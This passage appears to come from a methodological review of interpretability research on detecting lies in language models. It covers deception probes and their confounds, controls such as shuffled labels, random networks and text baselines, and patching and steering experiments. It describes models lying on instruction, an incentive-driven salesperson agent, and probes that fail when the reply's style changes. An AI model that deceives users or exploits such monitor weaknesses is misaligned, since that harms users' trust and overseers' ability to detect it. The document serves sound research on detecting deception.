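These charts can reveal when a model's written explanation doesn't match how it calculated the answer. Suppose a user asks a model to work out 37 × 24 and adds that they got 878. The correct answer is 888, but the model writes out several steps of multiplication and arrives at 878. From the text alone, this could be an arithmetic mistake.

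Suppose one feature represents the user's figure, has an activity of 4, and raises the score of "878" by 0.5 per unit of activity. Another represents the multiplication, has an activity of 3, and raises the score by 0.1 per unit. Their contributions are 2.0 and 0.3, so the graph would have a thick arrow from the user's figure and a thin one from the multiplication. The written steps would then be a justification for a number the model had largely copied. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs to examine a real case of unfaithful arithmetic.

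The arrows are approximations computed from the model's activations and weights, and they apply to one prompt. The names on the boxes usually come from a labeller. If the feature labelled "the user's figure" responded to any three-digit number, the arrows could be accurate and the interpretation still wrong. Even a correct graph would not show whether the model's explanation was a lie, because the model may have had no information about how it reached 878.

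## Other explanations for a visible pattern, and the controls that test them

A figure can separate honest from deceptive answers cleanly even if nothing in the model represents lying. The two groups may differ in something else, such as the words of the prompt, or the analysis may have produced the pattern from noise. Shuffling the labels shows whether the analysis finds patterns in noise, but a different control is needed to identify a direction that detects the word "deceptive", because the groups really do differ in that word.

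### What else differs between the groups

| Possible source of the pattern | How it arises | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Only the deceptive prompts ask for wrong answers | True and false answers under one prompt, or a harmless request for wrong answers |
| Negation | The lies are mostly denials | Equal numbers of lies that affirm and lies that deny |
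| Topic | The lies concern crimes and the honest answers concern homework | The same questions in both groups |
| Style | Deceptive replies are shorter or more hesitant | Both kinds of reply in several styles, some of them kept out of training |
| Role-play | Only the deceptive prompts assign a character | The same character telling the truth |
| Mention of deception | The text discusses lies, as a confession does | Honest text about lying |
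| Unusual text | False statements are less predictable than true ones | False answers that the model finds more likely than the true ones |

Von Klinski and colleagues built several of these controls and used them to test eight published probes and an adapted version of one. When false answers followed a persona prompt and true ones followed the plain prompt, most probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the persona prompt. They also wrote a compliance test, in which the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false one obeys it. In one example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the replies are "(13)" and "[11]".

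| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts under honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo Research's version) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

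The third probe looks robust in every column except the last. The score of 0.032 there means it rated nearly every obedient wrong answer as more truthful than a disobedient right one. A heatmap based on this probe might highlight disobedience rather than lying.

Two further tests cover likelihood and belief. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which together make a false answer more likely than the true one. Apollo Research's probe scored 0.399 on this test. In the belief test, a persona privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to say so. Apollo Research's probe scored 0.747 on this test, and four of the other published probes scored above 0.99.

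The researchers' own probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, which is unsurprising because its training data include questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is stronger evidence, since it had not trained on them. But controls rule out only the explanations they test. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

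Researchers can correct for negation, which is a confound, by giving it its own direction, as Bürger and colleagues did. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether this correction helps with other lies by applying seven kinds of probe to four sets of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The corrected probe averaged an AUROC of 0.48 and ordinary logistic regression 0.47, both slightly worse than chance.

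In one of the four sets, models falsely deny knowing how to do something hazardous. Logistic regression scored 0.14 and 0.13 on this set at two depths. A probe trained on half of the set scored about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations do separate lies from honest replies. However, every lie in the set is a denial, so if the honest replies are mostly admissions, a probe could reach 0.95 by recognising denials. Almost any confound that runs through a whole dataset is compatible with high accuracy within it.

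### Eight styles and four models

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how much style can disrupt a seemingly near-perfect probe. The study used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with one asking for deliberately false answers. Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token of the reply, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on separate test questions at every model size.

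The models often failed to lie. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies contained the correct answer. These replies gave Kumar a control, because a probe that detects lies should give them lower scores than successful lies. But the AUROC was nearly the same for both. At 4 billion parameters it was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones, and at 27 billion it was 1.000 and 0.998.

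Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, or possibly an intention to deceive, but not whether the model deceived anyone. The check for failed lies is crude because it only searches the reply for the expected answer. It counted a reply as a lie for naming World War II when the answer key had "WWII". But a few such mistakes couldn't produce near-perfect scores in both groups.

The results by layer support the same explanation. In all four models, the AUROC was already above 0.98 within the first fifth of the network, where the activations may mostly reflect the system prompt. Kumar therefore excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, but this doesn't remove the problem because the residual stream carries information from early layers into later ones.

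Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and applied the same probes without retraining them. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies.

| Parameters | No added style | Average of eight styles | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.820 (formal academic) |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) |
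| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.672 (pirate) |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.544 (pirate) |

The other three styles were childlike, slang and poetic. In the largest model, the probe's performance fell close to chance in every style. The prompts still told the model to give a false answer, so a probe that detected this instruction in any context would still have worked. The probe had apparently learned something narrower, perhaps how the instruction affects a reply in a neutral style.

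Training on more varied text seemed to fix the collapse. Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The AUROC averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

The paper's results suggest that the extra styles were not the main reason for the recovery. In the second experiment, the probe for the 27-billion-parameter model trained without extra styles averaged 0.921 on those four styles, up from 0.485 in the first. Kumar explains that this probe used layer 34 instead of layer 27. Adding the extra styles raised the average by only another 0.062. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model trained without extra styles also improved, from 0.78 to 0.92, even though Kumar reports a change of layer only for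 the larger model. Both layers of the larger model had looked almost perfect on neutral text, so the usual test did not show which one would fail.

Kumar also tested whether the probes only respond to uncertainty about the next word, which is one version of the "unusual text" explanation. The entropy of the logit-lens predictions was never correlated more strongly than 0.454 with the probe's score. Removing everything in the activations that varied with entropy reduced the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence against the uncertainty explanation, at least for lies the model is told to produce in a system prompt.

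### When the text baseline falls below chance

A text-only baseline is a classifier that sees the words but not the activations. If it classifies the answers as well as a probe does, the activations may contain no more information than the text. Kumar's baseline was a logistic regression trained on the word counts of each reply, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection. Kumar subtracted the baseline's AUROC from the probe's and reported the difference as the gain from activations.

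| Parameters | Activation probe | Text baseline | Reported gain | Gain if the baseline counts as at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.557 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.552 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.499 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so even a perfect probe can improve on it by at most 0.5. The reported gain of 0.522 exceeds that limit because the baseline's AUROC was 0.478, meaning it ranked the replies slightly the wrong way round. Such a ranking still contains information, since reversing it would raise the AUROC to 0.522. Kumar acknowledges that baselines below 0.5 inflate the gain.

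Kumar still interprets the increase in gain from 0.442 to 0.522 as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways more distinct from surface text. But every probe scores almost 1, so the gain is roughly 1 minus the score of the baseline, a word-count classifier. The trend therefore reflects changes in that classifier's score, and it may also be noise. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive test replies, an uninformative classifier's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03, and both low baselines are closer to 0.5 than that.

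Word counts are also a weak baseline because they can't detect factual errors that a knowledgeable reader would notice in the text. In one of Kumar's examples, the model gives Route 66 as the road revisited in the title of Bob Dylan's album, when the correct answer is Highway 61. *Caught in the Act* (2025) used a stronger baseline by comparing its deception probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which judged from the text whether the arguments were deceptive.

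A fair baseline should also receive everything that could have influenced the activations, including the system prompt. Kumar's baseline evidently did not receive the system prompt, because the words "deliberately give a false answer" would have let it sort the replies perfectly.

### With enough dimensions, any labels separate

A direction that perfectly separates the examples used to find it may mean nothing. To find one, look for a list of weights w such that

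xᵢ·w = +1 for each deceptive activation, and −1 for each honest one

Fitting a linear probe exactly to N labelled activations in D dimensions means solving N equations for D unknown weights. If N is no larger than D and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible set of labels, even one that records whether each question has an even number of letters. An offset adds one more unknown, so 4,096 dimensions are enough to separate any labelling of 4,097 activations in general position. With more activations, some labellings can't be separated, but at 8,194 activations half of them still can.

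The difference of means has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose activations vary equally in all D dimensions, and a researcher splits N of them into two equal groups at random. Along the difference between the two averages, the same activations will be about

2√(D/N)

standard deviations apart. For 400 answers in 4,096 dimensions, that is 6.4, so a scatter plot along this direction would show two clusters with a wide gap between them. For new answers the expected gap is zero. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, which makes the false gap smaller, but the remedy is the same: draw examples that played no part in computing the direction.

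### Thirty-two significant pictures out of 640

New examples don't help if the researchers try many figures on them and publish the best. Suppose they compute 20 candidate directions, using different prompts and estimators, at each of 32 layers. That makes 640 pictures. If none of the directions has anything to do with lying, and each picture has a 5% chance of looking significant, the expected number of significant pictures is

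640 × 0.05 = 32

These 32 would probably cluster. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a chance pattern at layer 14 is likely to appear at layers 13 and 15 too. A layer-by-token scan would then show a band of colour, which is easy to mistake for the stage where the model forms its lie.

The best of many pictures can appear to separate honest from deceptive answers by chance. Among 640 independent AUROCs produced by chance, the highest would typically be about 0.63 with 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers, and about 0.79 with 20 of each.

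The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of attempts, which gives 0.05 / 640, or about 0.00008. This is stricter than necessary when the attempts resemble one another. A better method is to shuffle the labels, draw all 640 pictures again, and record only the best score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often shuffled labels produce a best score as high as the real labels did.

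Such searches are common. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried deception probes with several pairs of honest and deceptive instructions at different layers, and reports scores for the best combination. This is a sensible way to build a detector, but the best score is a fair estimate only if the combination was chosen on different data. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for most of their probes using validation examples from each probe's own training data, then tested the probes on personas.

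### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Language researchers met these problems before anyone drew pictures of lying. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the activations or simply memorises words. They gave each word a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. "Run" might always be label 7, whether it is a noun or a verb. Nothing about grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They then calculated

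selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence about grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the use of fixed random labels as a control because they make an oddly trivial task, which pure memorisation solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

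*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a good result, using probes that read the internal state of small networks trained on formal tasks. On one task, tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. The paper shuffled whole sequences rather than single positions. The equivalent for deception is to shuffle whole replies. Tokens from one reply share a topic and a label, so a probe can score well by recognising the reply if its tokens are split between the training and test data.

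Position in the text also needs a control, because if lies tend to come late in a reply, a probe can succeed by detecting late tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a similar problem by shuffling labels only among states recorded at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

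A probe can have high selectivity without detecting deception. For example, a probe that detects the word "deceptive" in the prompt would be 100% accurate on real labels and 50% accurate on shuffled ones, which is the highest possible selectivity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property being probed, which is too strong a claim for deception. The shuffled-label control rules out memorisation, but it does not rule out any of the confounds in the first table.

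A shuffle can also fail to detect the effect it is meant to test for. Kumar applied PCA to the differences between paired honest and deceptive activations, then randomly flipped the signs of the differences 1,000 times. No component of the real data had significantly more variance than the flipped data, and Kumar concludes that deception forms no statistically significant subspace. But PCA usually subtracts the average, which removes any effect shared by all the lies, whereas flipping the signs keeps that effect in, as the alternating signs in LAT do.

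In the earlier example of (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), the largest variance is 1, but it rises to 9 if the signs of the second and fourth points are reversed. The test could hardly have found a shared direction, however strong. If the PCA didn't subtract the mean, reversing signs would make no difference.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

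*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with language models. It takes BERT, an older Google model, replaces all its learned weights with random ones, and passes 300 film reviews through it. It then plots a grid of layers against principal components and colours each cell where the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the 5% significance level. Several cells are coloured, even though the network has learned nothing. The paper says that correcting for multiple tests should remove them.

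Probes are a harder case because they can find real information in a random network's activations. The paper reports results for sentiment probes trained on 1,000 reviews, using activations from the trained BERT and from 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. A random layer scrambles its input without erasing it, so words such as "awful" still leave a trace in the activations, and the probe learns which traces go with bad reviews.

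For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In another test, probes predicted the location of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Probes on the word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model did clearly better by its last layers, so it learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

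To test a figure that seems to show deception, researchers would pass the same transcripts through a network whose layers have random weights and draw the same figure. If honest and deceptive answers still separate, the words in the transcripts are enough to explain the pattern. If they don't, the pattern must depend on something the trained model computed, but that could be the topic, the tone or the fact that a character is speaking, rather than deception.

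The paper turns such comparisons into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The same formula works for shuffled labels and random directions, but each comparison tests something different. For example, the paper suggests randomly rotating the activations. A logistic-regression probe with the usual penalty on squared weights scores the same after retraining on rotated activations, so rotation can't test that probe's result. Rotation can help test claims about individual neurons, which should lose their meaning when the axes change.

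A random direction is a weak control because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, which a random one tends to miss. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. A stricter control splits honest replies at random into two groups and takes the difference between their average activations. This direction reflects how the model's activations normally vary but has no connection with lying.

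### Orderly pictures from disordered inputs

Some figures look meaningful regardless of their input. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined attention maps, grids that show how much each token draws on every other token. Researchers often read these as relations between words, such as a link from "Labradoodle" to "dog". When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the maps still looked linguistically structured.

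Reading an activation as a representation of the word at its position may be unreliable, for two reasons. Attention mixes information between positions, so by the middle layers an activation is no longer closely aligned with the embedding of its original word. The layers also transform activations non-linearly between attention steps.

Abdelhalim and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their tone suggests. They give no score for how structured the maps looked before and after the changes. In a second experiment, they predicted properties of words, such as whether something has fur, from BERT's embeddings. Shuffling the properties lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another, although they describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones. The shuffled scores are well above the 0.01 for random numbers, which supports the more modest claim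 that part of the original score comes from the structure of the data. Replacing only the categories, so that a dog might become a kind of furniture, reduced the first score only from 0.25 to 0.23.

None of this measures how much readers trust such figures. Bolukbasi and colleagues came closer when their annotators found themes in BERT's random directions as often as in its neurons, but they had asked the annotators to look for themes. A direct test would be to show people heatmaps from real and shuffled directions and ask them which replies are lies and how sure they are.

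### What the controls cost, and what a correlate is good for

Statistical controls take little compute, even if it is impractical to run every control on every figure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffled labels, rotations and partly randomised networks require no retraining, and that many need a single forward pass or less. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A heatmap that prompts an experiment needs less support than one presented as the result.

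Good examples take more work to produce. Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset has 8,916 replies, and the first author checked each question by hand. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. Matching examples too closely can also remove part of what the researchers want to study. If a model hesitates because it is lying, comparing equally hesitant answers removes that difference.

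Another objection is that a monitor may need only a correlate. Kumar suggests that a probe for deceptive instructions could flag a model operating under them, even when its answer happens to be correct. *Telling FIBS* (2026) claims in its title that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch unspoken deception, but it describes direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed.

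This is a fair defence of a detector, because its users care about errors, not the reason for each correct alarm. But the correlate has to hold wherever the detector runs, and Kumar's correlate failed on a request to talk like a pirate. The defence also doesn't cover a caption identifying the red words as the places where the model lies, because a high detection score can't establish what the activity represents.

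### A minimum set of controls

Most research teams can run the following controls for a figure presented as showing deceptive activity. Figures of rotating directions also need a comparison with a harmless task that has the same answer swap, such as the puzzle about what Bob sees.

1. **Matched honest text.** Draw honest answers to the same questions on the same colour scale. Include an honest confession and a truthful character, because false alarms are likely there. If the colours depend on a threshold, report how many honest texts determined it. A 1% false-alarm rate estimated from 1,000 texts rests on about ten of them.
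2. **Held-out prompts.** Compute the direction from some prompt wordings and draw the figure with others. New questions under the old prompt don't test whether the direction depends on its wording.
3. **Random directions.** Make 99 directions from random splits of honest replies and draw the figure with each. If the real direction gives the largest contrast, p is 0.01.
4. **Shuffled labels.** Shuffle whole replies and repeat every step, including the choice of layer, tokens and colour scale. Shuffling only at the last step leaves out the effect of those choices.
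5. **A text-only baseline.** Give a capable language model the full transcript, with the system prompt, and ask it to sort the answers. Run it again with only the replies. If it succeeds only with the prompt, the activations may simply be carrying the instruction forward.
6. **Examples chosen before looking.** Pick the transcripts at random from the test set, or write down the list before computing any scores, and print them all. State how many layers and directions the researchers tried. If one of ten heatmaps shows a red lie, readers should see the other nine.

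## Interventions that test whether the pictured activity causes the lie

Controls such as matched prompts and random directions can show that a pattern accompanies lying rather than some other difference between two groups of answers, but only changing the activity can show whether it helps produce the lie. Several teams have done this with instructed lies. By altering about 1% of a model's attention heads, they got it to give mostly true answers to prompts that asked for false ones. It is less clear whether these heads contribute specifically to lying or help the model follow any unusual instruction.

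### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues divide experiments on a model's activity into four kinds:

- **Correlation** experiments check whether the activity predicts the behaviour, including on unfamiliar text. Heatmaps, scatter plots and probes all belong here.
- **Manipulation** experiments strengthen or suppress the activity and compare the result with a baseline. They can establish that the activity affects the behaviour.
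- **Termination** experiments remove the activity and measure how much performance suffers, as in studies of brain lesions. They test whether the activity is necessary.
- **Recovery** experiments remove everything connected with the concept, then put back only the identified activity. If the behaviour returns, the activity is sufficient.

Recovery is the hardest test to do properly. If researchers remove one direction and then add the same amount back, they restore the original activations, so the lie is bound to return. The test is informative only if they remove much more than they restore. Most experiments on lying use manipulation or termination instead.

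### How researchers change an activation

Take the earlier example of a token with activation (3, 1) and a deception direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 2.6. Researchers can change the activation in several ways:

| Intervention | New activation | In the example | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength 2 | h + 2d | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Removing the direction | h − (h·d)d | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
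| Zero ablation | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Patching from an honest run | The honest run's activation, here (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | −2.0 |

In practice, researchers apply zero ablation to the output of an attention head or an MLP, because zeroing the whole residual stream would erase everything the model had computed for that token.

Patching can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. If copying activations from an honest run into a lying run makes the model tell the truth, the lie depended on the activity they replaced. If copying activations from a lying run into an honest run makes the model lie, that activity is enough to cause a lie, at least when the rest of the run is honest. Steering shows that adding a direction can change the answer, but the model may not use that direction when it lies without steering.

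### Disabling parts of Llama-3.1-8B

Huan and colleagues used zero ablation to find where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forms a lie it has been instructed to tell. They focused on the template markers between the question and the reply, where false answers had appeared in their logit-lens grid. They zeroed the MLP outputs at these markers in five neighbouring layers at a time and averaged their graded lying score over 200 prompts. The score fell sharply when they zeroed layers within roughly the first 15, and it fell most around layer 2.

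A lower score could mean that the model was broken, since gibberish also scores lower than a convincing lie. The team therefore checked the answers separately and confirmed that the model had switched to telling the truth. Zeroing the same MLPs had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. The true answers seemed to get worse around layer 2, but the team attributes this to a change of phrasing that its automatic check didn't recognise.

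Huan and colleagues next blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information reaches the answer. Information moves to the markers from the subject of the question, such as "Australia", around layer 10, and from words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token before the reply around layer 13. Blocking these routes disrupted lying. The researchers describe the markers as a scratchpad and conclude that the model uses them specifically for lying. They found similar structures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in somewhat later layers.

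The comparison with truth-telling is too weak to support the word "specifically". A model answers a plain question truthfully by default, but to lie it has to combine the question with an instruction. The markers may be where it combines a question with any unusual instruction. A better comparison would be "Name an Australian city other than the capital". The model could truthfully answer "Sydney", the same answer it might give when lying about the capital. If zeroing the same MLPs made it answer "Canberra" here too, the scratchpad would not be specific to lies.

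### Twelve heads out of 1,024

Huan and colleagues then zeroed single attention heads in layers 13 and 15, and found that only a few of the 64 had much effect on lying. Testing every set of 12 heads in the model would take about 2.6 × 10²⁷ experiments, so they searched greedily. They started with the head whose removal reduced lying most, then repeatedly added the head that reduced it most in combination with those already chosen. Finding 12 heads this way takes 12,222 comparisons.

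The experiment used questions on which the model rarely hallucinated but almost always lied when told to. Zeroing the 12 heads brought P(lying) down to about the hallucination rate. Because P(lying) also counts gibberish as a lie, it can fall that far only if the model gives the correct answer about as much probability as it does when nobody asks for a lie. Damage to the model therefore can't explain the result.

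The effect also appeared in longer answers. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it correctly described the founder of Amazon.

The search tries so many combinations that it could pick heads that happen to suit the questions used, so the result needs confirming on new questions. Zeroing 12 random heads would be another useful control. The single-head results suggest that this would do little, but several heads may matter together even if none matters alone. Even if the result held up under both controls, the 12 heads could be carrying the instruction to the rest of the model. Zeroing them would then stop the lie in much the same way as deleting the words "tell a lie" from the prompt.

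### Patching honest activity into a lying run

Campbell and colleagues used patching instead. They recorded the outputs of attention heads while Llama-2-70b-chat judged statements under an honest prompt, then inserted them at the last 25 tokens of runs with a lying prompt. Without a patch, the model prompted to lie gave the correct answer 2% of the time. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised this to 63%.

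The rise to 63% is limited evidence that the patch restored honesty, because the model could answer only "True" or "False", and a patch that left it guessing would have raised its accuracy from 2% to 50%. The next step gives stronger evidence. The researchers left one head at a time out of the patch and kept the 46 whose omission lowered accuracy on a sample of 50 statements. Patching only these 46, which are 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of scientific facts, more than patching all 320 heads in the five layers did. The researchers suggest that some of the other heads counteract the effect.

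They tested the same 46 heads on other topics and prompts, and patched in both directions. A selection of the results shows how much the effect varies (all figures are the percentage of correct answers):

| Lying prompt and topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
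| Original prompt, inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| "In a lying manner", scientific facts | 99.4 | 2.5 | 98.1 | 32.7 |
| "In a deceptive manner", companies | 98.4 | 2.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 |

In the second row, the patched model was still less accurate than guessing. In the third row, the patch restored almost all the correct answers, although the researchers had chosen the heads with a different prompt. In the last row, putting activity from an honest run into the 46 heads almost completely stopped the lies, so the lies depended on what those heads normally did under the lying prompt. But putting that lying activity into an honest run produced hardly any lies, so something else must also contribute.

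The patch may carry the right answer itself as well as a disposition to be honest, because it comes from a run on the same statement in which the model was about to answer correctly. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the activity they identified could represent truth, intent or the answer tokens. Their results for different numbers of tokens are some evidence against the simplest possibility, that the patch gives the last token a finished answer. On scientific facts, accuracy was 8.8% when they patched only the last token, 35.2% when they patched the last five, and 70.4% when they patched the last 15.

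The prompt that asks for swapped answers without mentioning lies could have been a useful control, but the model mostly failed to follow it. It still answered between 81% and 91% of the statements about scientific facts correctly, so the patch had few wrong answers to correct.

The team also used a method called LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while making it impossible for a linear classifier to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy changed most when they applied it to layers 19 to 23 or 25 to 29. This suggests that the model uses information about truth in those layers when it chooses an answer.

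### Do the same heads produce the rotation?

Yang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from lying runs into honest ones, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted to know whether the heads that drive lying also rotate the truth direction across layers. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each, and measured the effect on the answer by the normalised logit shift:

normalised logit shift = (D before − D after) / D before

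Here D is the logit, or score, of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. If patching lowers D from 4 to 1, the shift is 0.75. A shift of 1 means the two answers are tied, and a shift of 2 means the model now favours the wrong answer as strongly as it had favoured the right one. The paper calls D an absolute difference, but the calculation has to keep its sign, or a complete reversal from 4 to −4 would count as no change.

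The normalised rotation change is the rotation between the original and patched honest runs, divided by the rotation between the honest and lying runs. If lying normally lowers the cosine by 1.4 and patching lowers it by 0.7, the result is 0.5.

Patching most heads individually had little or no effect on the answer. The heads with the strongest effects were in layers 13 to 15. When the team patched the top-ranked heads together, up to 30 at a time, a handful recovered most of the effect on the answer, and the rotation increased along with it. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either measure.

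The top heads were bound to affect the answer more than random ones, because the researchers had ranked them by that effect. The increase in rotation is more informative, because the researchers did not use it to rank the heads. A stricter control would draw the random heads only from layers 13 to 15, because many heads in other layers may have little to do with the task.

Unlike the earlier experiment on Llama-2-70b-chat, this one used average activations from the lying runs. If the average covers equal numbers of true and false statements, it carries no information about whether a particular statement is true. A patch that only pushed the model towards "False" would make it answer incorrectly for true statements but correctly for false ones. A patch that makes it answer incorrectly for both must change how the model's answer depends on its internal representation of whether the statement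 is true. This fits the idea that the heads carry something like the instruction to lie.

The paper's introduction claims evidence of a causal link between the behaviour and the rotation, but the conclusion of the experiment claims only that the two seem to have a common cause. The weaker claim is right, because the patch changed both at once, and the changed answer could itself account for the rotation. Researchers could test the rotation itself by reversing the truth component in an honest run, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the model starts to lie.

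### Evidence that middle layers matter

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct point to similar layers. Huan and colleagues zeroed heads and found the most influential ones in layers 13 and 15, while Yang and colleagues used patching and found them in layers 13 to 15. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering had the largest effect on the model's judgements about deception when applied in layers 11 to 15.

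*Interpretability of LLM Deception* reports a similar result for 20 models. A small set of layers and heads was responsible for lying, all in the third of the three stages the paper describes, where the truth directions diverge. Steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to layers in that stage.

This agreement is good evidence that the middle layers contribute to instructed lies. It doesn't show that their contribution is specific to lying, because the lying prompts in these experiments require the model to apply an instruction to its answer, and the honest ones usually don't.

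### Steering towards honesty

Huan and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding an honesty direction in the middle layers while it answered prompts that asked for lies. The share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60% at a strength of 1.0 and fell to 0% at −1.0. These opposite effects make it unlikely that steering only disrupts the instruction to lie, because disruption should make lies less common at either strength. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of the change depends on this direction.

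To check for side effects, they tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Steering strength | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (towards lying) | 57.1% |
| 0 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 (towards honesty) | 59.4% |
| 1.0 (towards honesty) | 59.7% |

Steering towards honesty lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice test by about two points, which suggests little damage. Steering towards lying lowered it more, but that drop could come from damage or from the model lying on the test. The test also can't rule out damage to the model's writing.

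The researchers then tried the method on incentive-driven lies. A model acted as a salesperson for three rounds of conversation with a simulated buyer and received separate scores for honesty and sales. The researchers varied the salesperson's personality prompt to measure the trade-off between the two. Steering towards honesty generally reduced sales, but the steered agents still sold more than unsteered agents with the same honesty score. A direction computed from instructed lies therefore seems to affect lies that nobody explicitly asked for.

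A fixed direction may still work better on some inputs than others. Zou and colleagues compared it with a contrast vector, which they compute for each input by running the model on it under two opposite prompts and subtracting the activations. The contrast vector was significantly more effective, but it takes more computation because the model has to process each input several times.

### The best detector may steer poorly

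A direction that identifies deception accurately can have little effect when researchers add it to the model. Bajwa and Poesio tested this on the deception directions behind their heatmaps. They scaled each direction so that a strength of +1 covered the gap between the average honest and average deceptive activations. They then measured the normalised indirect effect (NIE), a measure they took from Marks and Tegmark:

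1. Show the model two worked examples, then a transcript, and ask whether the assistant in the transcript was deceptive.
2. Calculate PD, the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO".
3. Average PD over honest transcripts, deceptive ones, and honest ones with steering applied to the tokens of the transcript.
4. Calculate NIE = (PD steered − PD honest) / (PD deceptive − PD honest).

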